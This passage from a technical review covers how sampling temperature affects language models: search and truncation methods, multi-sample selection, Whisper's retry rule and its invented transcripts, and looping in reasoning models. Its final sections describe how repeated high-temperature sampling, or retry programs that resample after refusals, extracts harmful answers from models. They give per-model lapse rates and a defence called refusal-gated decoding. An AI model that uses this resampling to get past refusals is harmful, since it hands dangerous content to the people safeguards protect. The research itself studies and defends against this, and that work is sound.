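| Beam search, width 3 | 81.5 | 29.2 | 28.8 | 6.9 |
| EDEN | 80.5 | 32.8 | 31.3 | 7.4 |

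EDEN explored between 598 and 1,018 branches on average, depending on the test, against 1,200 for beam search. The margins of error on HumanEval are about 7 points, so EDEN's lead there is uncertain. Even so, these results are better evidence for using entropy as a signal than anything in the EDT tests. EDEN uses the extra computation at uncertain points to compare alternatives, and its final choice isn't random. But it ranks the alternatives by the model's own probabilities, so, like power sampling, it can favour a wrong answer to which the model gives a high probability.

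### Min-p at high temperatures

If a high temperature does harm mainly by making the model sample improbable tokens more often, truncation might make it safe. In the earlier example with 10,000 improbable tokens, each one is about 0.3% as likely as the top token at T = 2, so min-p with a threshold of 5% of the top token's probability removes them all.

*Turning Up the Heat*, the paper that introduced min-p, reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other samplers in models of 1 to 123 billion parameters, especially at high temperatures. It also reported that human evaluators clearly preferred min-p's output. The ICLR conference selected the paper for an oral presentation in 2025.

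Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and disagreed. The original min-p paper had left out the human scores for plain temperature sampling, a third of the scores collected. They compared min-p with plain sampling and top-p on quality and variety at three temperatures, for 12 comparisons in all. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, only the one for quality against plain sampling at T = 3 still favoured min-p.

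They also ran GSM8K at 31 temperatures from 0 to 3. They gave each sampler the same number of settings, because a sampler with more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. Min-p's best scores were then largely indistinguishable from the others'. They accept that there is weak evidence that min-p helps at high temperatures, but every sampler did worse there than at ordinary temperatures.

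La Rosa's results help explain why the two sides disagree. On the six robust models that La Rosa tested with truncation, no method clearly improved on plain sampling at T = 0.7 or 1, but on the fragile models at T = 1.3, every method helped. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7% on MMLU-Pro with plain sampling, 40% with min-p, and 49% with top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose scores are close to the highest. Greedy decoding scored 54%. Truncation can therefore recover most of the accuracy lost at a high temperature, but here the system would have scored higher without raising the temperature.

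The choice of sampler may also matter less in larger models. Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling*, found gaps of 2 to 3 points between samplers in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and less than 1 point in a 32-billion-parameter model. They also found that extra randomness doesn't always increase variety. On a set of common-sense questions, nearly all the variety was already present at T = 0.5, and higher temperatures mostly lowered accuracy.

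### Why many samples can favour a higher temperature

The case for randomness is stronger when the model answers the same question several times. If each sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, the chance that at least one of K samples is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each sample is correct with probability p = 0.2 and a model draws K = 8 independent samples, all eight are wrong with probability 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The set therefore contains a correct answer about 83% of the time, a measure researchers call pass@K. That higher rate is useful only if a person or program can recognise the correct answer, because someone who picks one of the eight at random is still right only 20% of the time.

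With greedy decoding, eight samples are no better than one because they are identical. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how the chance of a correct answer changes with temperature for individual questions. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, using four models on tests of programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

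Nearly all questions followed one of two patterns. If greedy decoding solved the question, the chance of a correct answer started at 1 and fell as the temperature rose. If it didn't, the chance started at 0, rose to a single peak and then fell. For many of the easier questions in the second group, the peak came at a temperature very close to zero, so a little randomness was enough to get the model away from its wrong answer. This is the clearest evidence that randomness can help a model that is stuck on a wrong answer, as the proposal intends, although the questions came from ordinary benchmarks rather than novel conditions.

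A mixture of the two patterns explains why the best temperature depends on the number of samples. Suppose half of the questions follow each pattern:

| | Solved greedily | Not solved greedily | Average, one sample | Average, at least one correct in eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Higher temperature | 70% | 20% | 45% | 92% |

A single sample at the higher temperature scores 5 points below greedy decoding, but eight samples score 42 points above it if correct answers can be recognised perfectly. Accuracy barely falls on questions the model already solves greedily, because at least one of the eight samples is nearly always right.

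Experiments support this reasoning. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* found that lower temperatures tended to work better with few samples. In *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025), higher temperatures generally improved pass@K.

If the best temperature varies by question, a system could also spread its samples over a range of temperatures. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) drew 1,024 samples at each of several temperatures from 0 to 1.2. Together, these samples solved more problems than 1,024 samples at T = 0.6 alone, although part of the gain may have come from drawing more samples in total.

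Orly and colleagues kept the total number of samples the same and found that mixing temperatures helped only modestly. The best possible mix beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples, but most of that advantage disappeared once they tuned a single temperature to the number of samples. Mixing helps so little because it leaves fewer samples for each temperature. Suppose two questions have different best temperatures, each giving a 20% chance of a correct answer per sample, and a compromise temperature gives 12% on both. If eight samples are split evenly between the two best temperatures, each question gets four at the right one. Those four have a 59% chance of including a correct answer, and if the other four are useless, that is worse than the 64% chance from eight samples at the compromise. In their simplified model, splitting does better only if the best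 temperature is more than twice as good as the compromise.

They also tested what happens when the questions used for tuning are much easier or harder than those the model gets in use. Even with large mismatches, about 90% of the temperatures chosen this way lowered performance by less than 10%. That is encouraging for a system whose questions become harder. But they changed only the mix of easy and hard questions within a benchmark, so the result doesn't cover new kinds of questions.

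### Choosing by vote

Majority voting returns the answer that appears most often among the samples. It needs no outside check, and it works when correct reasoning tends to reach the same answer while mistakes lead to many different ones. If 20% of samples are correct and the rest are spread evenly over 40 different wrong answers, the correct answer is the most common one in a large enough set. If one wrong answer makes up 30% of samples, voting picks that answer instead, and adding samples makes this more certain.

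Majority voting makes a model's most common answer more likely to be selected, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose each sample is right with probability 0.6 and the wrong answer is always the same. A majority vote is then right 68% of the time with 5 samples and 85% of the time with 25. If the probability is 0.4 instead, the vote is right 32% of the time with 5 samples and 15% of the time with 25.

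A higher temperature can't fix this when the answer is a single token, because temperature never changes which token is most likely. It only makes the vote closer. At T = 2, the probability of 0.6 falls to 0.55, and the majority of five votes is right 59% of the time instead of 68%. When the model reasons before answering, a higher temperature can change which final answer is most common, but not necessarily for the better.

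Voting also requires answers that can match. Evans and colleagues took the most common of five answers from Llama-3.2-3B. Compared with greedy decoding, this raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73.5% to 78.7% but lowered it on HumanEval from 27.0% to 19.6%. The margins of error on HumanEval are wide, but a drop would make sense because two correct programs are rarely identical, while GSM8K answers are numbers, which are easy to match.

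Samples often share errors because they all come from the same model. In Pawar and colleagues' tests, for example, GPT-5.4's samples often seemed to agree on a wrong answer, which voting can't correct. The 83% figure above holds only if each sample has a 20% chance of being correct on every question. If a model instead solves a fifth of the questions every time and the rest never, its average accuracy is still 20%, but eight samples include a correct answer for only 20% of the questions. Real benchmarks usually fall between these two cases, so an average score can't show how much repeated sampling will help.

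### Choosing with a verifier

In best-of-n selection, the system generates n answers and returns the one that a verifier scores highest. The verifier may be a program that runs tests on code, a proof checker, a person or another model. It can choose a correct answer that appears only once among the n.

How far this helps depends on how often the verifier accepts wrong answers. Suppose it simply accepts or rejects, and the system returns the first answer it accepts. If p is the chance that a sample is correct, s the chance that the verifier accepts a correct answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one, then the share of accepted answers that are correct is

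ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Under novel conditions, the model can produce fewer correct answers and a trained verifier can accept more wrong ones. The table shows the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers in every case.

| Chance that a sample is correct | Verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Verifier accepts 40% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
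| 20% | 69% | 36% |
| 2% | 16% | 4% |

Drawing more samples doesn't change these figures and only makes the verifier less likely to reject every sample. A system that keeps sampling until one passes will therefore nearly always return an answer, and on the hardest questions that answer will usually be wrong. If the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, an accepted answer is no more likely to be correct than a single sample.

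A verifier that is a trained model may come close to this on unfamiliar inputs, as the trained detectors of wrong answers described earlier did. If the verifier learned from data similar to the model's, it may also share the model's misconceptions and accept the mistakes the model makes most often.

Checks that don't rely on learned judgement are more reliable under novel conditions. A proof checker applies the same rules to a new theorem as to an old one, and a program either passes a test or fails it. But tests can miss errors. Suppose each sample has a 0.1% chance of solving a hard programming problem, and the tests pass every correct program and 1% of the wrong ones. Only about 9% of the programs that pass are correct. Raising the temperature helps here only if it increases the chance of a correct program by a larger factor than the chance of a wrong program that passes.

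## Retrying at higher temperature: Whisper and repetition loops

Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, automatically raises its temperature when a transcript looks faulty. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, can get stuck repeating themselves, and a higher temperature often stops the repetition. Extra randomness can break a loop, but it doesn't supply a fact or a reasoning step that the model lacks.

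### Whisper's retry rule

Whisper transcribes audio in segments of up to 30 seconds. In a longer recording, it uses the timestamps it predicts for one segment to decide where the next one begins, so a bad transcript can spoil the segments after it. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), who introduced the model in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, gave it the following retry rule:

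1. Transcribe the segment at temperature 0, using beam search with five candidates.
2. Compute the average log probability of the tokens and the compression ratio of the text.
3. Accept the transcript if the average is at least −1 and the ratio is at most 2.4.
4. Otherwise, transcribe the segment again at 0.2, then 0.4, and so on up to 1.0, until a transcript passes both checks.

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per token, so the first check catches text to which the model assigned low probability. The second check catches repetition. Compression software replaces repeated strings with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more than ordinary text. A ratio above 2.4 means the transcript shrinks to less than 42% of its original size.

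Whisper needs the second check because a model can assign very high probability to text it is repeating in a loop. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a reasoning model starts to loop, the entropy of its next-token distribution drops toward zero. If Whisper behaves the same way, a looping transcript would easily pass the log-probability check.

If all six attempts fail, the program keeps the last one, made at T = 1.0. Whisper's developers have said that higher-temperature attempts loop less often but are more likely to be wrong, according to the GDELT Project's *experiments with whisper asr model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback*. The developers recommended switching the retries off for users who want stable output. The program passes a segment's text to the next segment as context only if it produced that text at a temperature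 below 0.5, which limits the damage from a high-temperature attempt.

Whisper estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and if this exceeds 0.6 and the average log probability is below −1, it outputs nothing for that segment. OpenAI's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* cancelled retries for segments that appeared silent, because sampling doesn't affect the no-speech estimate. However, a segment with a looping transcript could count as silent when the program decided whether to retry but not when it decided whether to delete the text, so the loop could stay in the transcript. OpenAI's *Bugfix* later limited the exemption to segments whose average log probability is also below −1.

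### What the retries add to accuracy

Radford and colleagues measured Whisper's word error rate on seven sets of long recordings, adding one rule at a time. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The table gives the rates for three of the seven sets and the overall average, in percent.

| Rules in use | TED talks | Late-night television | Interviews (CORAAL) | Average of all seven |
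|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 3.95 | 5.16 | 22.0 | 11.0 |
| + beam search | 4.16 | 5.71 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| + retries at higher temperature | 4.16 | 5.71 | 20.0 | 10.6 |
| + silence rule | 3.56 | 4.61 | 19.4 | 10.2 |
| + text of the previous segment | 3.42 | 6.16 | 18.1 | 10.0 |
| + limit on the first timestamp | 3.51 | 5.26 | 19.1 | 10.0 |

Once beam search was in place, adding the retries changed none of the seven error rates. Radford and colleagues nevertheless call beam search and the temperature schedule crucial for transcribing long audio reliably. They also write that each rule lowers the error rate overall, but their figures don't support this for the retries.

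"Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision" reports that loops are more frequent with greedy decoding, so beam search may already have prevented most of the loops that would have triggered a retry. Retries might have helped more if they had been added directly to greedy decoding, but the paper's table doesn't include that combination. The silence rule, which deletes text instead of sampling a replacement, lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%.

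Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* reports that the retries can also make transcription up to six times slower, which matches the six temperatures on the list.

### Invented sentences

Word error rate can understate the harm a wrong transcript does. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's Whisper service on 13,140 short recordings from interviews with people who had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. The researchers transcribed every recording in April 2023 and again in May, then looked for cases where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the person had spoken.

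A manual review confirmed invented text in 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one of them, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the May transcript added one about dipping sticks in egg wash.

Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts with invented text to be harmful. Some described violence, and others contained made-up names, family relationships or illnesses, or added links to websites. Whisper turned one recording about a boy taking an umbrella into a story in which he killed several people.

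Inventions appeared in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the control group's. Longer pauses may explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% in the control group, and recordings with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce inventions.

The study doesn't isolate the retry rule as a cause. Koenecke and colleagues left the temperature at its default of 0, expected nearly deterministic output, and suggested that the variation came from Whisper's reliance on language modelling. But according to OpenAI's documentation, quoted in the forum thread *what does the temperature parameter in the Whisper Create transcription API call do?*, the software raises the temperature automatically when it is set to 0. The retries may therefore have produced some of the invented text,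 though showing this would require a second set of runs with retries switched off.

Their search method also favoured random inventions because it missed any that were the same in both runs. Even so, 125 of the 187 recordings must have produced inventions in both runs to give a total of 312, so running Whisper again usually replaced one invention with another.

When Koenecke and colleagues repeated the test in December 2023, only 12 of the 187 recordings still caused Whisper to invent text. They attribute the drop to updates OpenAI made to Whisper in November.

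Whisper also invents text without randomness. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) set the temperature to 0 and gave the large-v3 model 301,317 recordings without speech, such as animal sounds, machines and silence. The model produced text for 40.3% of them. About 9% of these outputs contained loops, and two phrases, "thank you" and "thanks for watching", made up about 35% of all the outputs. Such phrases are common in online videos, and Barański and colleagues think that training on video transcripts is a strong factor.

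They then compared ways to prevent invented text, using speech clips that Whisper transcribed correctly until they added other sounds before or after the speech. With the added sounds, the word error rate was 104.8%. (The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors.) Using a detector called SileroVAD to remove the parts without speech before transcription reduced the rate to 8.0%. Deleting loops and known invented phrases from the finished transcript reduced it to 17.1%, and combining the two methods reduced it to 6.5%. They didn't test retries at higher temperatures.

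Later methods change the model. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports over 80% less invented text on audio without speech, with no loss of accuracy on speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, adjusted Whisper's internal activations while it ran. The share of non-speech recordings with invented text fell from 73% to 14% for the small model and from 87% to 27% for large-v3, with a small loss of accuracy on speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) notes that earlier research suggests the inventions are systematic rather than random. If so, sampling again is a poor remedy, because the model's probabilities still favour the same kind of text.

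### How often reasoning models loop

Loops are also common in small reasoning models at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave several open models problems from the AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

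| Model | Answers that looped at T = 0 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

The two OpenThinker3 models learned from answers written by QwQ-32B. If they had learned its behaviour perfectly, they would loop no more often than it does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B also looped more on harder problems, in 51% of its answers to the hardest and 13% of its answers to the easiest.

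Looping fell as the temperature rose and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. But the OpenThinker3 models still wrote much longer answers than QwQ-32B at the same temperatures, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a "stopgap".

### What a higher temperature can and can't repair

To find out why, they trained small models on an artificial task. The model has to travel from a start point to a goal through a junction with five paths, only one of which leads to the goal. At the junction, the training examples take the correct path 70% of the time and go back to the start the other 30%. Going back is easy to learn, but the training method can't teach the model which path is correct, so the model spreads the 70% evenly over the five paths, giving each 14%. Going back, at 30%, is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding picks it every time and the model loops.

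Sampling can get the model out of this loop, but it doesn't favor the right path over the wrong ones. The temperature formula gives the correct path a probability of 14% at T = 1 and about 15% at T = 2. This probability can never exceed one sixth, because the four wrong paths are always as likely as the correct one. The trained models behaved much as the formula predicts, reaching the goal in 5% of attempts with greedy decoding and in about 20% at higher temperatures, which is no better than picking one of the five paths at random.

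Some models' training data also included examples of taking a wrong path, returning to the start and trying again. At T = 1, such a model reached the goal in 72% of attempts, but it took 67 steps on average, while a model that had learned the examples perfectly would need 25.

Randomness worked much better in a second version of the task, where the training examples showed random choices among the five paths until one led to the goal. The models learned to give the paths nearly equal probabilities, with small preferences that persisted from one visit to the next. Under greedy decoding, they kept returning to the same paths and reached the goal in 44% of attempts. At every positive temperature tested, they succeeded about 99% of the time, and their routes were about as short as those in the training examples.

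Even here, changing the training examples worked better than adding randomness. Pipis and colleagues made the examples favour paths not yet visited, and greedy decoding then succeeded every time. These models had learned to avoid options that had already failed, like the guessing agent that never repeats a label.

Real reasoning is harder to divide into paths, but the researchers examined one loop closely. OpenThinker3-1.5B had begun to repeat itself on a problem about pairing letters. They cut its answer just before the final loop, had each of two models continue it 50 times, and used GPT-5 to check whether each continuation contained an insight needed for the solution.

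| Continuations with a key insight, of 50 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 1 | 8 |
| QwQ-32B | 34 | 32 |

The higher temperature gave the smaller model a better chance of progress, but QwQ-32B was still four times as likely to find an insight. The exact ratio means little because it comes from a single problem.

### Loops that survive a higher temperature

Some tasks keep producing loops even when sampling is fairly random. Duan and colleagues built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as calculating a square root to hundreds of digits. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped on about 5% with reasoning switched on. More randomness reduced looping, but loops of repeated digits persisted even at a temperature of 1. Long calculations often contain correct runs of repeated digits, which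 can trigger a loop.

Duan and colleagues also tried to predict loops of repeated statements from the model's internal activations. For most models, their detector raised an alarm more than 1,400 tokens before the repetition began. For Qwen3-8B, it caught 64% of the loops in advance but also flagged 30% of normal answers. Only 1.5% of that model's answers to SuperGPQA, a set of general graduate-level questions, contained such loops. If the detector performed equally well there, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, and a system that raised the temperature at each alarm would mostly disturb normal answers.

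Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, found frequent loops at the ordinary temperature of 0.7. They asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists, such as the 88 constellations. With reasoning switched off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts at the constellation list. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly correct, and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans". Rewording the request and most changes to the sampling settings didn't stop the loops.

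A common alternative is a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. A penalty of 1.15 reduced repetition in several cases. At 1.30, however, one model produced broken code in 22 of 30 attempts at the same program, because the penalty also applied to commands the program needed to repeat. The same setting changed the end of a standard refusal from "help with that" to "help with thus".

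Lazaridis and colleagues had more success editing a small number of the models' weights. On new prompts and random seeds, the number of looping answers fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. When they let the two larger models write for longer, though, many of the remaining failures became what they call "doom looping", in which the model spends thousands of tokens revisiting and rephrasing a fact that it can't recall.

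Doom looping would be hard to fix with a retry rule like Whisper's. Text whose wording keeps changing compresses less than an exact loop, so the compression check might not detect it. Even if the check triggered a retry and the higher temperature ended the repetition, the model would still have to fill in a fact it couldn't recall, so its answer would be a guess.

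## Effects on refusals of harmful requests

Raising the temperature makes a model's refusals less reliable. Up to T = 1, the effect on a single answer is usually small and can make refusal more or less likely, but at T = 2 seven open models lost about 8% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. The risk is larger when a user asks repeatedly, or when a program treats a refusal as a failed output and tries again. Software can prevent most of the loss by using greedy decoding to determine whether the model refuses, and the higher temperature only for other answers.

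### Why the opening words matter

Safety training changes the first words of a model's answer more than any later ones. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

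The researchers then tested the version of Llama-2-7B that had received no safety training, which gave harmful answers to 69% of the instructions. When they began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" and let the model continue, the share fell to 2%. The model had learned from ordinary text that help rarely follows this opening.

Training can therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than its first few tokens. Qi and colleagues found signs of this when they compared the token probabilities of trained and untrained models along the same harmful answers. The probabilities differed much more for the first few tokens than for later ones. One reason is that people who write training examples almost never begin a harmful answer and then refuse. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal also gets little feedback on what it would do after a different opening.

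This makes refusals vulnerable to sampling. If the sampler draws a compliant opening, the model has had little training in how to return to a refusal. But many unusual openings also lead to refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su et al., 2026) examined requests that Qwen2.5-7B refused under greedy decoding, nearly always starting with "I'm sorry, but I". At T = 2, 43% of the model's samples departed from the greedy opening within four tokens. Yet on the same requests it lost only about 7% of its refusals, because it usually refused in other words.

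Whether a model will refuse a request seems to be largely determined before it writes anything. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's activations at the end of the request. For all seven models they tested, it predicted whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, with an AUROC of at least 0.992.

Developers can also train refusals that depend less on the opening of an answer. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) nearly tripled how strongly models suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before it commits to an answer. The paper nevertheless describes the safety training of current models as shallow.

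### Refusals between T = 0 and T = 1

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the sampler's random draws, at each of four temperatures. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the percentage of prompts whose label differed between seeds at the same temperature.

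| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 9.2 | 12.0 |
| 0.3 | 9.9 | 12.7 | 15.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.3 | 17.2 | 20.1 | 18.6 |
| 1 | 12.6 | 23.6 | 22.8 | 18.4 |

Labels varied even at T = 0, where the seed should make no difference. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on which requests they process together, and this can change which token has the highest probability. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text for all five seeds on only 17.6% of prompts. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found a smaller effect in other tests with greedy decoding, where the verdict changed between runs in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.

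Full compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0% of answers, so more variation didn't mean more compliance. Larsen suggests that sampling at a higher temperature may have produced less coherent answers that failed to engage with the request, so the low figure isn't evidence of better safety.

The two results are compatible because a label can change in either direction. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests on average. If it always complies with the same 5% of prompts, no label changes between seeds. If it has a 5% chance of complying with any prompt, about 23% of prompts will get mixed labels over five seeds. The average is the same in both cases, but in the second, a user who keeps retrying can eventually get an answer to any prompt.

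Some of the changes were also between refusal and partial compliance. On average, 24.9% of prompts had mixed labels across their 20 answers. This fell to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

Other tests also find little change up to T = 1. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) sampled four models' answers to about 90 risky prompts. The failure rates of GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B stayed roughly the same from T = 0 to T = 0.8. In a test on other prompts, the Gemma model's failure rate rose from 5.5% at T = 0 to 7.6% at T = 1.

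The fourth model, GPT-OSS-20B, saw its failure rate drop from about 8% to 3%, but most of the drop must have come from fewer garbled answers rather than fewer failures to refuse. Broadwater counted garbled text as a failure, and at T = 0 it made up 6.1% of this model's answers, while harmful answers and other failures to refuse made up less than 2%.

### Refusals at T = 2

Howard and colleagues tested higher temperatures on seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters. They used 2,650 prompts from three public safety datasets. The models should refuse 1,300 of these and answer the other 1,350, some of which only sound dangerous. Each model answered every prompt once with greedy decoding and ten times each at T = 1, 1.5 and 2.

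Three safety classifiers judged by majority vote whether each answer was a refusal. The researchers then counted how many of a model's refusals under greedy decoding remained refusals under sampling. On average, 96.8% did at temperature T = 1 and 91.9% at T = 2. At T = 2, the figure ranged from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on the largest dataset to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on the smallest.

These figures depend on truncation, which kept most of the high-temperature text coherent. With its usual settings, Llama-3.1-8B produced garbled text in nearly every completion at T = 2, so the researchers gave it a stricter truncation method. The judges may also have missed some cases where a model stopped refusing. They agreed with the majority of human annotators on 45 of 50 answers, and they labeled the other five as refusals when most annotators did not.

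Some lost refusals were garbled text rather than harmful answers, and others came from harmless prompts that the model should have answered. On JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, for example, Gemma-4-E4B answered 71% with greedy decoding and 77% at T = 2.

Sampling also adds refusals. With greedy decoding, Qwen2.5-7B refused 1,019 of the 1,300 harmful prompts. In an average pass at T = 2, it lost about 76 of those refusals but added about 41 on prompts it had answered under greedy decoding, so the total fell by only about 35. Qwen3.8-27B's refusal rate dropped more, from 88.3% to 78.7% on the harmful prompts in the largest dataset, partly because the model produced more garbled text.

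Prompts that a model answers harmlessly carry less risk. When the greedy answer was neither a refusal nor harmful, the judges labelled between 0.7% and 1.4% of the T = 2 samples as harmful, depending on the model. This rate matters for false alarms, when a trigger fires on an ordinary request and raises the temperature of an answer that would have been harmless. The figures cover only T = 2, so they don't show how much of this harm the extra temperature caused.

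### Repeated draws

A user who wants a harmful answer can ask again after a refusal, so the added refusals don't make up for the lost ones. If each draw at T = 2 has an 8.1% chance of losing a refusal, and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one loss in ten draws is

1 − 0.919¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The table shows the percentage of prompts refused under greedy decoding for which Howard and colleagues observed at least one coherent, non-refusing answer in ten samples.

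| Model | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9 | 25.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

The observed shares are well below 57%, partly because the 8.1% includes garbled text and the table doesn't. For Qwen2.5-7B, this explains only a little of the gap. The model gave a coherent non-refusal in 6.2% of its samples on harmful prompts that it had refused greedily. If every prompt carried that same risk, ten draws would produce at least one on 47% of prompts, not 25%. (The 25% also covers 88 harmless prompts that the model had refused.)

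The rest of the gap arises because lapses cluster on certain prompts. Suppose the model always refuses 80% of prompts and lapses on the other 20% in 40.5% of draws. The average lapse rate is still 8.1%, but ten draws per prompt would produce at least one lapse on only about 20% of prompts, which is nearly all of the vulnerable ones.

Larsen's results show the same clustering. In 87% of the combinations of model and prompt, none of the 20 answers fully complied. In half of the remaining 454, getting a compliant answer took no more than two attempts on average. Answers to requests about copyrighted text were especially inconsistent. For 89% of these requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm produced answers that varied that much. Larsen suggests that models answer inconsistently when it is unclear whether a request is harmful.

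Because failures cluster on certain requests, most refusals hold up under repeated draws, but weak ones offer almost no protection. A low average failure rate can therefore hide a group of requests that the model answers nearly every time someone persists.

A retry program can make these repeated draws even if the user asks only once. Google's older advice to raise the temperature after a stock fallback reply would apply to many refusals, since they are short and use stock phrases. A program that counts refusals as failures and resamples until it gets something else selects the rare answers in which the model didn't refuse. Best-of-n selection has the same problem if its verifier rewards helpfulness and scores refusals low. A retry program should treat a refusal as a finished answer.

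### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues propose a way to keep refusals without giving up the variety of a high temperature. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The model begins its answer with greedy decoding.
2. After each of the first few tokens, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings. "I" could still become "I cannot", so the model continues.
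3. If the text no longer matches any opening on the list, the software discards it and samples a new answer at the high temperature.
4. If the text still matches, the model finishes the refusal greedily and the software returns it.

The discarded tokens don't influence the new answer, so the model samples it from the same distribution as it would without the check. The list combines common refusal openings with others that the researchers collected for each model. They kept an opening only if at least 98% of the calibration answers that began with it were refusals.

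At T = 2, 98.3% of greedy refusals survived with the method, up from 91.9% without it. The share of refused prompts with at least one coherent lapse in ten samples fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%, depending on the model. For requests the model doesn't refuse, the check added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time. Writing out a full greedy answer first would have nearly doubled that time. A variant that first runs a classifier on the model's activations added at most 0.5%.

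Screening every request with a separate safety classifier preserved a similar share of refusals, but it also stopped the model from using the high temperature on many requests it would have answered. In JailbreakBench, one such classifier sent up to 77% of these requests to greedy decoding. Another alternative, SafeDecoding, uses a second, safety-tuned model to guide the first two tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, it preserved about as many refusals, but the model answered only 34% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, compared with 86% under refusal-gated decoding.

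The new method can't help if the model complies with a harmful request under greedy decoding, and it preserves mistaken refusals along with justified ones. On a set of harmless prompts, sampling at T = 2 raised Gemma-4-E4B's answer rate to 77%, while the gated version answered 68.5%. The tests covered only answers of up to 128 tokens, with extended reasoning switched off.

The list of openings misses some refusals too. For Qwen2.5-7B, the software passed 20% of the greedy refusals on to sampling, and the model then failed to refuse in about a fifth of those cases. Across all seven models, most of the missed refusals began by deflecting the request, objecting to it, or declining in words not on the list. Only about 8% began as if the model would comply.

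### Testing refusals at the temperature in use

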